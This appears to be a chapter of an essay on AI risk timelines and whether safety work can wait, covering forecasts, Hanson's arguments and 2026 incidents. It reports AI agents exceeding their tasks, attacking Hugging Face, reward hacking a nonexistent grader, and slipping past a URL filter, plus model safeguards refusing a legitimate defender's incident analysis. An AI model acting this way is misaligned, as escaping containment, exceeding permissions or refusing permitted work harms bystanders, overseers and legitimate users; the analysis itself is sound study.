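Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can do, but forecasters define it differently. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and also superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), uses a demanding definition. Metaculus, a site where anyone can make predictions, has a July 2026 list of AGI questions that includes an easier and a harder version of the question.

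| Who | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, harder question | AI that, among other things, passes for human under hostile questioning and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
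| Metaculus, easier question | AI that, among other things, passes a simpler conversation test and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | A cycle of self-improvement that leads to far greater capability | 2 to 10 years from mid-2025 |

The dates are medians, except in the last row. The condition on the Institute's forecast makes a big difference. Its experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Half of that probability falls before 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40 per cent. This figure is approximate because it combines medians from many people.

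Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. In an extreme example given by Narayanan and Kapoor, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95 per cent, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could pass those exams and still be unable to do most jobs.

These forecasts support part of premise 4, since most of the forecasters don't expect AI to outperform professionals at everything within three years. But none of the questions is about catastrophe, and a terrorist with a good enough AI assistant wouldn't need AGI to cause one.

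Forecasts have also moved in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, conducted in the months after the release. Most of those asked said dangerous systems now looked slightly further off than they had a year earlier. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." Helen Toner said forecasts had shortened by much more since ChatGPT came out, from many decades to between a few years and 20. Russell said the case for safety work had never depended on the danger being imminent.

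AI scores on some tests then rose much faster than people generally expected in late 2025. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at the launch was 0.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

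The comparison between 0.5 and 62.7 per cent is fair because the second figure comes from the Foundation's standard software, which gives no company's model special help. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers. That score suggests how much the program around a model can improve its results, but it isn't comparable with the other two.

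Salvaggio wrote in October 2025 that apparent progress often came from design tricks that made AI seem more reliable. That claim is hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3, which gives players no credit for fluent wording. However, the test consists of games, and the Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits in mountaineering, because each time AI masters one, researchers discover how much the benchmark left out. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

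### From two days of work to four weeks

The trend in AI models' time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, can be extrapolated. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, about two working days. Going from 16 hours to 160, or four working weeks, would take about 3.3 doublings.

The date depends on how long each doubling takes. From 2019 to 2025, each took about seven months. More recent estimates are close to four months. AISI estimated 4.2 months using METR's 80% horizon, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives 4 to 4.5.

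| Time per doubling | Time from 16 to 160 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 × 7 ≈ 23 months | February 2028 |
| 4 months | 3.3 × 4 ≈ 13 months | April 2027 |

Both dates fall well within the three years that the sceptical argument covers. But a model with a 160-hour horizon would still fail half the time at tasks of that length. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that also grew tenfold, the new model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 31 hours, which is less than one working week.

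The trend could slow. Much of the recent progress has come from enormous increases in computing power, and companies can't multiply their budgets forever. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. Long tasks are also harder to train on, because each attempt takes longer and the result may be hard to judge. Governments or companies could also slow progress on purpose.

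Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is a large rise if accurate, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The calculation's starting point of 16 hours is also uncertain, because METR's measurements stop being reliable at that length. The two dates are therefore more useful as a check on the claim that large gains must be decades away than as predictions.

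### Why a longer horizon is not itself a danger

A time horizon measures what a model can finish when someone sets it a task, not what it tends to do or which people and systems it can reach. A model that could complete a month-long project but can only send text to one accountant has far less power than a much less capable model that controls a power company's switches.

For this reason, Stix and colleagues focus less on a system's capability than on where people use it, what it can affect and what they allow it to do. They suggest that before connecting a system to anything, a company should consider every action the connection would make possible, not only the one it intends.

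Capability and power are still related, because people are willing to hand over more to agents that can work alone for longer. A company has much less reason to check on an agent that can work alone for a month than on one that can work alone for an hour, and much more reason to give it the accounts and passwords it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the consequences of mistakes to restrain companies, while Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give agents wider access in more important settings. Agents can also gain access that nobody decided to grant, as OpenAI's agents did when they came across working logins for Hugging Face.

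## Whether safety work can wait

Premise 5 is about dangers that may be years away, so we have to ask what people would lose by preparing later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the best argument that they would lose little. He wrote it before the incidents of 2026, and his argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson's argument has four premises:

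1. AI abilities grow gradually, and competing suppliers offer systems of similar ability.
2. People can deal with most problems as they appear.
3. To control a system, people need to know in detail how it does real tasks, and they don't know that yet.
4. Money invested now will buy much more analysis later.

Hanson expects AI to spread much as energy and transport technologies did. The main alternative is a scenario called "foom", in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others and overpowers everybody. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson replies that breakthroughs cause jumps in narrow fields, but that these average out across something as broad as all mental work. If nobody gets far ahead, rival systems and people with AI advisers can keep any one system in check.

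The leading systems have indeed stayed close together. In hacking, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated company network. But Hanson also assumes that abilities won't grow faster than customers can use them, and this looks wrong. Models have become better at hacking much faster than most organisations adopt new tools, so even gradual progress can be too fast for the people who have to respond to it.

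Hanson argues that people can handle problems as they appear. He gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He grants that an AI running a company or an army could do substantial damage before it was stopped, but says owners and governments already know how to deal with managers and generals who stop obeying. He thinks liability insurance is enough for cars and planes, which can hurt bystanders.

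This works well when the failure is obvious. But OpenAI found out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. Hugging Face, a bystander, could not have claimed compensation before it knew who the attacker was. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. For smaller harms, liability might work as Hanson hopes, partly because it gives companies a reason to prevent accidents.

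Hanson's third premise is his best. In 2015 some sceptics asked what Alan Turing could have done in 1945 to prevent computer hacking. He might have told people to lock up their punch cards. Similarly, nobody in 2015 could have guarded against agents that leave notes for one another in a service that supplies them with software. But researchers now have such agents and records of what they did, so a lack of detail about the threat is a much weaker reason to wait in 2026 than it was in 2015.

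The fourth premise depends on how long the money stays invested. At a return of 3 per cent a year after inflation, the money doubles in about 23 years. Over the three years that the sceptical argument covers, it grows by only 9 per cent, which does little to make up for starting late.

Hanson is puzzled that many safety researchers reject foom but still want to start early. He asks why early work on controlling AI is especially valuable if AI advances like other technologies. One possible answer is that the work may take a long time, even if the danger approaches gradually.

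### A start-date calculation

In an invented example, a danger will arrive in year 2, year 6 or year 12, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. Protection against it takes four years to build. We can start now or wait until year 3:

| Plan | Protection ready | In time if the danger arrives in | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, four years of work | Year 4 | Year 6 or 12 | 80% |
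| Start in year 3, four years of work | Year 7 | Year 12 | 40% |
| Start in year 3, two years of work | Year 5 | Year 6 or 12 | 80% |

If the work takes just as long later, waiting halves the chance of finishing in time. If waiting halves the work, the chance is the same as for starting now, and waiting is the better plan because it takes less work. Work that starts in year 3 has to finish before year 6, so it must take less than three years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than a year of work.

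Neither plan helps if the danger arrives in year 2. People would then need a quicker, cruder measure, such as cutting agents off from the internet.

The table also assumes that the protection will fit the danger. If work begun now has only a 50 per cent chance of fitting the systems that arrive, starting now gives useful protection in time in only 40 per cent of cases. That is no better than waiting until year 3 to start work that takes four years but is certain to fit.

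To choose between these cases in practice, we would need to know how likely an early danger is, how long the work takes, and how much of it must be done in sequence. A company can hire more engineers to check more code at once, but it can't test a safety method on next year's models until next year. We would also need to know why we expect the work to get faster. Better tools might be developed even if safety work waits, but some of the knowledge that makes later work easier comes from people who started early.

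OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks that would take a person hours, so safety research may soon need much less human time, which is a reason to wait. But developers can use the same agents to build more capable models, which might bring the danger forward from year 12 to year 6.

### Which work to do first

Some kinds of safety work lose more from delay than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord agreed with much of what Hanson says about missing detail, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, then discover that a different kind mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

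He thought other work was better done early:

- **Changing course.** If people are working on the wrong problem, the sooner they find out, the less effort they waste.
- **Building skills and organisations.** Training pays off for longer if it comes at the start of a career.
- **Growth.** An hour spent on recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- **Work in many stages.** If each stage of the research depends on the one before, extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start.

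Ord was least sure about the last of these. He noted that examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. He also allowed for some early technical research, because people need it to find out whether a risk is credible and to attract good scientists.

His advice assumed that AI of roughly human level was probably 25 to 35 years away. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that it might come much sooner. Future researchers can work on a danger that arrives in 2060, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in a few years. He also expected extra work on a problem to bring diminishing returns. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, going from 10 researchers to 20 should improve the odds of solving it about as much as going from 100 to 200.

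He compared work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away ("later"), using the median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. Work done now would be 1.5 times as well suited to the early case. The later problem would attract 10 times as much work in total, which makes each extra bit of work on it a tenth as useful. The value of work on the early case relative to the later one was therefore:

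0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

A second calculation assumed that work done now would attract more work in future, as Ord hoped. This reversed the result, making work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two results and tentatively favoured more work on the early case.

These figures are very uncertain. Taking everyone's lowest guesses in the first calculation gives about 0.1, and taking the highest gives about 150. The people guessing also worked at an institute that studied such risks. Because the calculations compare two kinds of safety work, they don't show whether either is a better use of money than curing malaria. But they do show that a small chance of early danger isn't by itself a reason to ignore that danger.

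The question of timing also applies to funding. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety research, grew by about 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. If funding keeps growing like that, a dollar saved for later will make less difference because much more money will be available. The essay also named the FTX Foundation as an important funder. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022, so projects that had waited for its money would have gone without it.

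None of this establishes a single right time to start safety work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for that uncertainty by doing different kinds of work. Some can prepare for a danger that comes soon while others train, recruit and study problems that will take decades.

### Waiting for a clear sign

Anyone who wants to delay safety work should be able to say when it should start. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post about Ng's Mars comparison, reports that LeCun expected important issues to arise once human-level AI was near, but thought that for the time being people should discuss them and not act. This policy works only if people can tell when human-level AI is near.

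Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that safety work can't wait. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but students with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too.

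He argues that no event will do the same for human-level AI, because people can always explain a new achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Experts can also be wrong about work they are doing themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he produced one three years later.

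Most of a panel of well-known AI researchers at a conference agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about what will be impossible in ten.

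Yudkowsky's historical examples are less persuasive than they look, because he picked inventions that did arrive soon. He acknowledges that other experts have said "fifty years" and been right. The examples show that such statements are little help in predicting when an invention will arrive, which is a problem for anyone who is sure the danger is near or sure it is far away.

The Hugging Face attack also worked a little like a fire alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and US regulators opened inquiries. But people, including Cotra and LeCun, still disagreed about what it meant, and Yudkowsky had predicted that kind of disagreement.

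### The trouble with acting early and acting late

The difficulty is older than AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a new technology is easy to change before people know what harm it will do, but that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

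Genus and Stirling complain that many scholars cite this dilemma but neglect Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and avoiding dependence on a few large installations. People can take these precautions without predicting the exact problem. For example, a hospital that introduces an AI agent can keep enough trained staff to work without it. If the agent turns out to have a dangerous fault, the hospital can then switch it off that day.

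This is a good answer to Hanson's point about missing detail, but the hospital has to pay staff whom the agent was meant to replace, possibly for years, and may never need them. Competition also pushes companies towards whichever model is currently best, and those that build their work around one supplier will find it harder to switch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar problem that it calls the evidence dilemma. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may be stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first.

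Better reporting would ease the evidence dilemma. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from around the world, asks governments to get more transparency from frontier developers and to set up reporting that produces evidence about risks. If developers had to report even small incidents in their internal tests, governments might have heard about the agents' misuse of a shared service weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Sceptics who say there is too little evidence to justify strict rules have good reason to support such reporting, since it could also show that they are right.

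### Early research that lasted and research that did not

More than a decade of research on AI safety gives us some evidence about whether early work pays off. In June 2016, sixteen months after Ng's Mars comparison, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems they thought researchers could study with the machine learning of the time. One was reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when it sees no mess might stop looking.

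Ten years later, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist. The paper had correctly identified the general problem, though it could not have predicted the message board and stolen passwords. But identifying the problem early did not solve it. Reward hacking was a standard topic in AI safety by 2026, and OpenAI still trained a model that did it on a large scale.

Learning from human preferences was more useful in practice. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robot then trained to earn high scores from that program. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, although nobody had written a definition of a backflip.

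OpenAI later used the same method on language models. In tests it published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method became a standard way to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The 2017 researchers had worked with simple robots and old video games, so this is a clear case of early safety research applying to systems that had not yet been built.

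Training on human feedback had drawbacks too. A model trained on people's judgments learns to produce what looks good to them. In one early experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Human feedback also made chatbots much easier to sell, which probably sped up the development of the systems that now worry safety researchers. Companies needed a way to make chatbots follow instructions, so they might have invented the method a few years later even without any concern for safety.

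Other early work has been much less useful so far. From 2014 MIRI pursued a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoning machine should make decisions, including how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Today's developers train a model on text and feedback instead of writing out its goals and rules of reasoning, and the theory has had little influence on that training. By early 2024 MIRI had become so pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time that it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

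Early writers also worried that someone could control a powerful AI with an absurd threat, because a machine that multiplied probabilities by outcomes might give in to avoid even a tiny chance of an enormous loss. This has not been a practical problem for language models, which generally don't make decisions that way. People can manipulate them more easily by hiding an instruction in an email.

The fear that machines would take orders too literally was partly right. Current models usually understand what people mean, and many of the agents in the July attack knew they were going beyond their task. Early writers foresaw that a system might understand its instructions and still pursue something else, but many popular examples were about machines that misunderstood.

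The research that lasted mostly dealt with training methods that already existed in a simple form, and researchers could test it at the time. Ng was therefore right to ask what productive work anyone could do, but an answer was available within two years. Hanson's view that control requires detail is also fairly well supported, since the most abstract work applied least to later systems. But researchers got that detail in 2017 from toy robots, long before anyone had a dangerous system to study.

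### How well repairs worked in 2026

Hanson's second premise was tested in practice in 2026, when two leading companies had to deal with a problem after it had appeared. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, stopped its external hacking evaluations. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

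The pauses showed that companies can stop when they choose to, which matters to anyone who hopes to fix problems as they arise, but the pauses didn't keep the problems from recurring. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to control which internet addresses it could look up, and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run. By 25 September, it had also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

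The September escape was much less serious than the July attack. Asking a chatbot for help does far less damage than breaking into a company, and OpenAI disclosed the escape within days. The difference may reflect better monitoring, or the agent may have had a more modest goal, and one comparison can't settle which. But in both cases an agent found a way out of an environment meant to contain it, and the September escape came less than a month after OpenAI had resumed its largest run.

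Testing before release seems to have worked better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI could deal with this problem as it appeared, before customers had the model, because it had prepared tests for that behaviour in advance.

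By early December, OpenAI had disclosed the case of the email-copying scripts and released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. No one outside OpenAI has published a comparison of how often its agents broke out or exceeded their instructions before and after the repairs, so it is unclear how much the repairs helped. A few months without another public disaster would be weak evidence that they worked, because such disasters were already rare.

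The repairs also depended on earlier work. OpenAI already had safeguards in its public products, so within weeks of the July attack it could test how well they restrained its agents. If it had needed to invent them first, the agents would have had to stay idle or run without safeguards for much longer.

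## What safety concern costs

Critics say that alarm about future AI distracts from present harms, that large companies use it to shut out rivals, that many warnings prove unnecessary, and that the resulting restrictions keep useful tools from people who need them. Any of these complaints could be right even if the dangers are real.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman and others signed the statement on extinction, an editorial in the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), says it dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had complained in May about science fiction presented as science. Such critics worry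 about present harms, including biased automated decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

Part of this claim is easy to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in style. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. These are the effects of the existential items on how people rated AI's immediate harms:

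| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers in the table is negative, though they all should be if talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms. That drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur. The third experiment could still have missed a drop of about 0.2 points. The only clearly significant result is the rise of 0.18, so reading about extinction may even have made people a little more worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

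This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But the participants read five short items once, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. Staff and legislative time are also limited in a way that ratings aren't. Someone can rate two dangers at 9 out of 10, but a ministry that has its ten AI specialists study bioweapons can't also have them check welfare decisions for bias, and a legislature has only so many days for AI bills.

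*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the survey result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to trace how governments and funders spent their money and time, and estimate what they would have done without the warnings. Fear of catastrophe might have diverted money from work on bias, or it might have made governments willing to spend more on AI overall.

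Price replied to Nature that people should care about both kinds of risk, because the same laws and institutions have to deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both. The argument is convincing for work that addresses both risks, such as defending agents against hidden instructions, but it doesn't help a funder with one grant left choose between two applicants who each address only one.

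People who want stronger AI rules may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to win public support, and it is also less likely to have pushed other issues off the public agenda.

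### Who gains from fear of AI

Nature's editorial also claimed that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. LeCun makes nearly the opposite charge, that companies spread fear to get regulation, which he calls regulatory capture. The term usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it should control, but in this debate it mostly means rules that large companies can afford to follow and their rivals can't.

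Futurism reports that in 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that used Claude and a US senator called for tougher rules. According to The Decoder, he said companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models, which anyone can download and run.

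LeCun said in January 2026 that governments should regulate what companies do with AI but leave research and development alone, according to the CFA Institute (2026).

Both sides have money at stake. Companies that sell access to closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). When LeCun first made the charge, he worked for Meta, whose strategy relied on open models. He now has his own company, AMI Labs, which Constantin says is building AI for industry. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) says he is also putting money and effort into a project to train a frontier model that many countries could share. These interests are a reason to check everyone's claims, but they aren't evidence of who is right.

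The companies' policy requests are better evidence. In July 2026 a powerful Chinese open model, Kimi K3, alarmed Silicon Valley. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competition, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. But a week later OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

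The letter weakens the charge against OpenAI, although signing a public letter is easy and companies may ask for other things in private. Amodei's denial does not exclude rules that stop short of a ban but still make open models harder to release. He argues that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards. Supporters value open models for the same reason, since no company can cut users off. The attackers' use of ARTEX with cheap Chinese models supports Amodei's worry, though an American rule would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing those models.

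By August, Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Many do, but an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, and 40 per cent at one with sales of $50 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting small developers. Open models are harder to treat fairly, because a requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would prevent developers of any size from publishing its weights.

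Some proposals would put most of the burden on the large companies. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi mentions a reply to critics of one bill. According to the reply, the bill would restrict no open models and would impose expensive duties on the closed frontier labs. The critics still called the bill an attack on open source. Zvi had not yet read the bill, so this is weak evidence about its contents.

Companies that warn about AI's dangers also can't control how governments respond, and the response can hurt them as well as their rivals. In June 2026, after reports that someone had got around the safeguards meant to stop people from hacking with Anthropic's Fable 5, the Trump administration turned to export controls and stopped the company from distributing both that model and Mythos 5.

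### The model that OpenAI held back

The best-known warning that looks unnecessary in hindsight came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a coherent page on many subjects, though it usually took a few tries and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the announcement's seven authors.

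The decision divided researchers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the next day, set out a case for releasing the model, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that developers have to consider misuse before releasing anything. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

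By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had built their own copies of GPT-2. Hugging Face also withheld a large GPT-2 model that year. Seven years later, it depended on an open model to investigate an attack. OpenAI reported a test by Cornell researchers in which a person picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72 per cent found these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles.

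The model could produce convincing fake news, but hardly anyone seems to have used it that way. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI watched forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns and saw people discuss misuse, but found no sign that they were writing the code for it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press attention after the announcement, so the warning may have given some people the idea. They concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

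OpenAI was therefore mostly wrong about the near future. The staged release probably contributed little to the lack of misuse, since other groups could build the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the model secret would not stop a determined attacker.

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 1 in 20, and that estimate was exactly right, there would still have been a 19 in 20 chance that its warning proved unnecessary. We can learn little about OpenAI's judgment from one such warning, but we could learn more from a long series. If someone gave 60 independent warnings, each with a claimed chance of 1 in 20, and nothing ever happened, we should suspect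 that the estimates were too high, because if they were right, the chance of that outcome would be only about 5 per cent.

The delay also did little harm. It lasted nine months, during which programmers were already using smaller versions of GPT-2 to complete code. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release in 2023. Staged release works only if the model does not leak before its full release, and the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first gave people access to it. The harm to trust is harder to measure, but people who remember GPT-2 may pay less attention when a company announces a more dangerous model.

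Price uses the space shuttle Challenger to show how much harm the opposite mistake can do. The day before the 1986 launch, engineers warned that the cold could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them and seven people died. He concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. This is a strong argument for precautions as minor as delaying a launch by a few days. It is weaker when the precaution would do a lot of damage if the warning proved unnecessary.

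### A defender blocked by safeguards

Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. While investigating the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after safeguards on leading American models blocked its work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Sacks as saying that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said a company under attack needs tools that will examine malicious code.

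Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the complaint's main point. The company's monitoring, which also uses language models, had already detected the break-in. Staff then wanted AI agents to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the attacker had done and which passwords it had touched. The providers' filters blocked these requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers. The company says the AI analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days.

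A later Hugging Face report identified the models the company had tried as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

The safeguards did hamper a legitimate defender, but some of the wider conclusions go beyond what Hugging Face reported. The safeguards blocked analysis of the attack, and Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure that the refusals let the attacker get any further. Running a model on its own computers also kept passwords and data about the attacker inside the company, which no hosted model could have done. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue's comments were harsher, and his business is built around open AI.

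The filters failed because defenders and attackers send much of the same text. For example, a record of a break-in contains the commands the attackers used. A model can't safely rely on users' claims to be defenders, because the hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 made that claim. The Hugging Face attack also shows what can happen when filters are missing, because the agents that carried it out were running without OpenAI's usual hacking filters.

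One solution is to vet defenders before they need help. Axios reported that by June 2026 OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, while Anthropic was still working on a formal programme for its strongest models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack.

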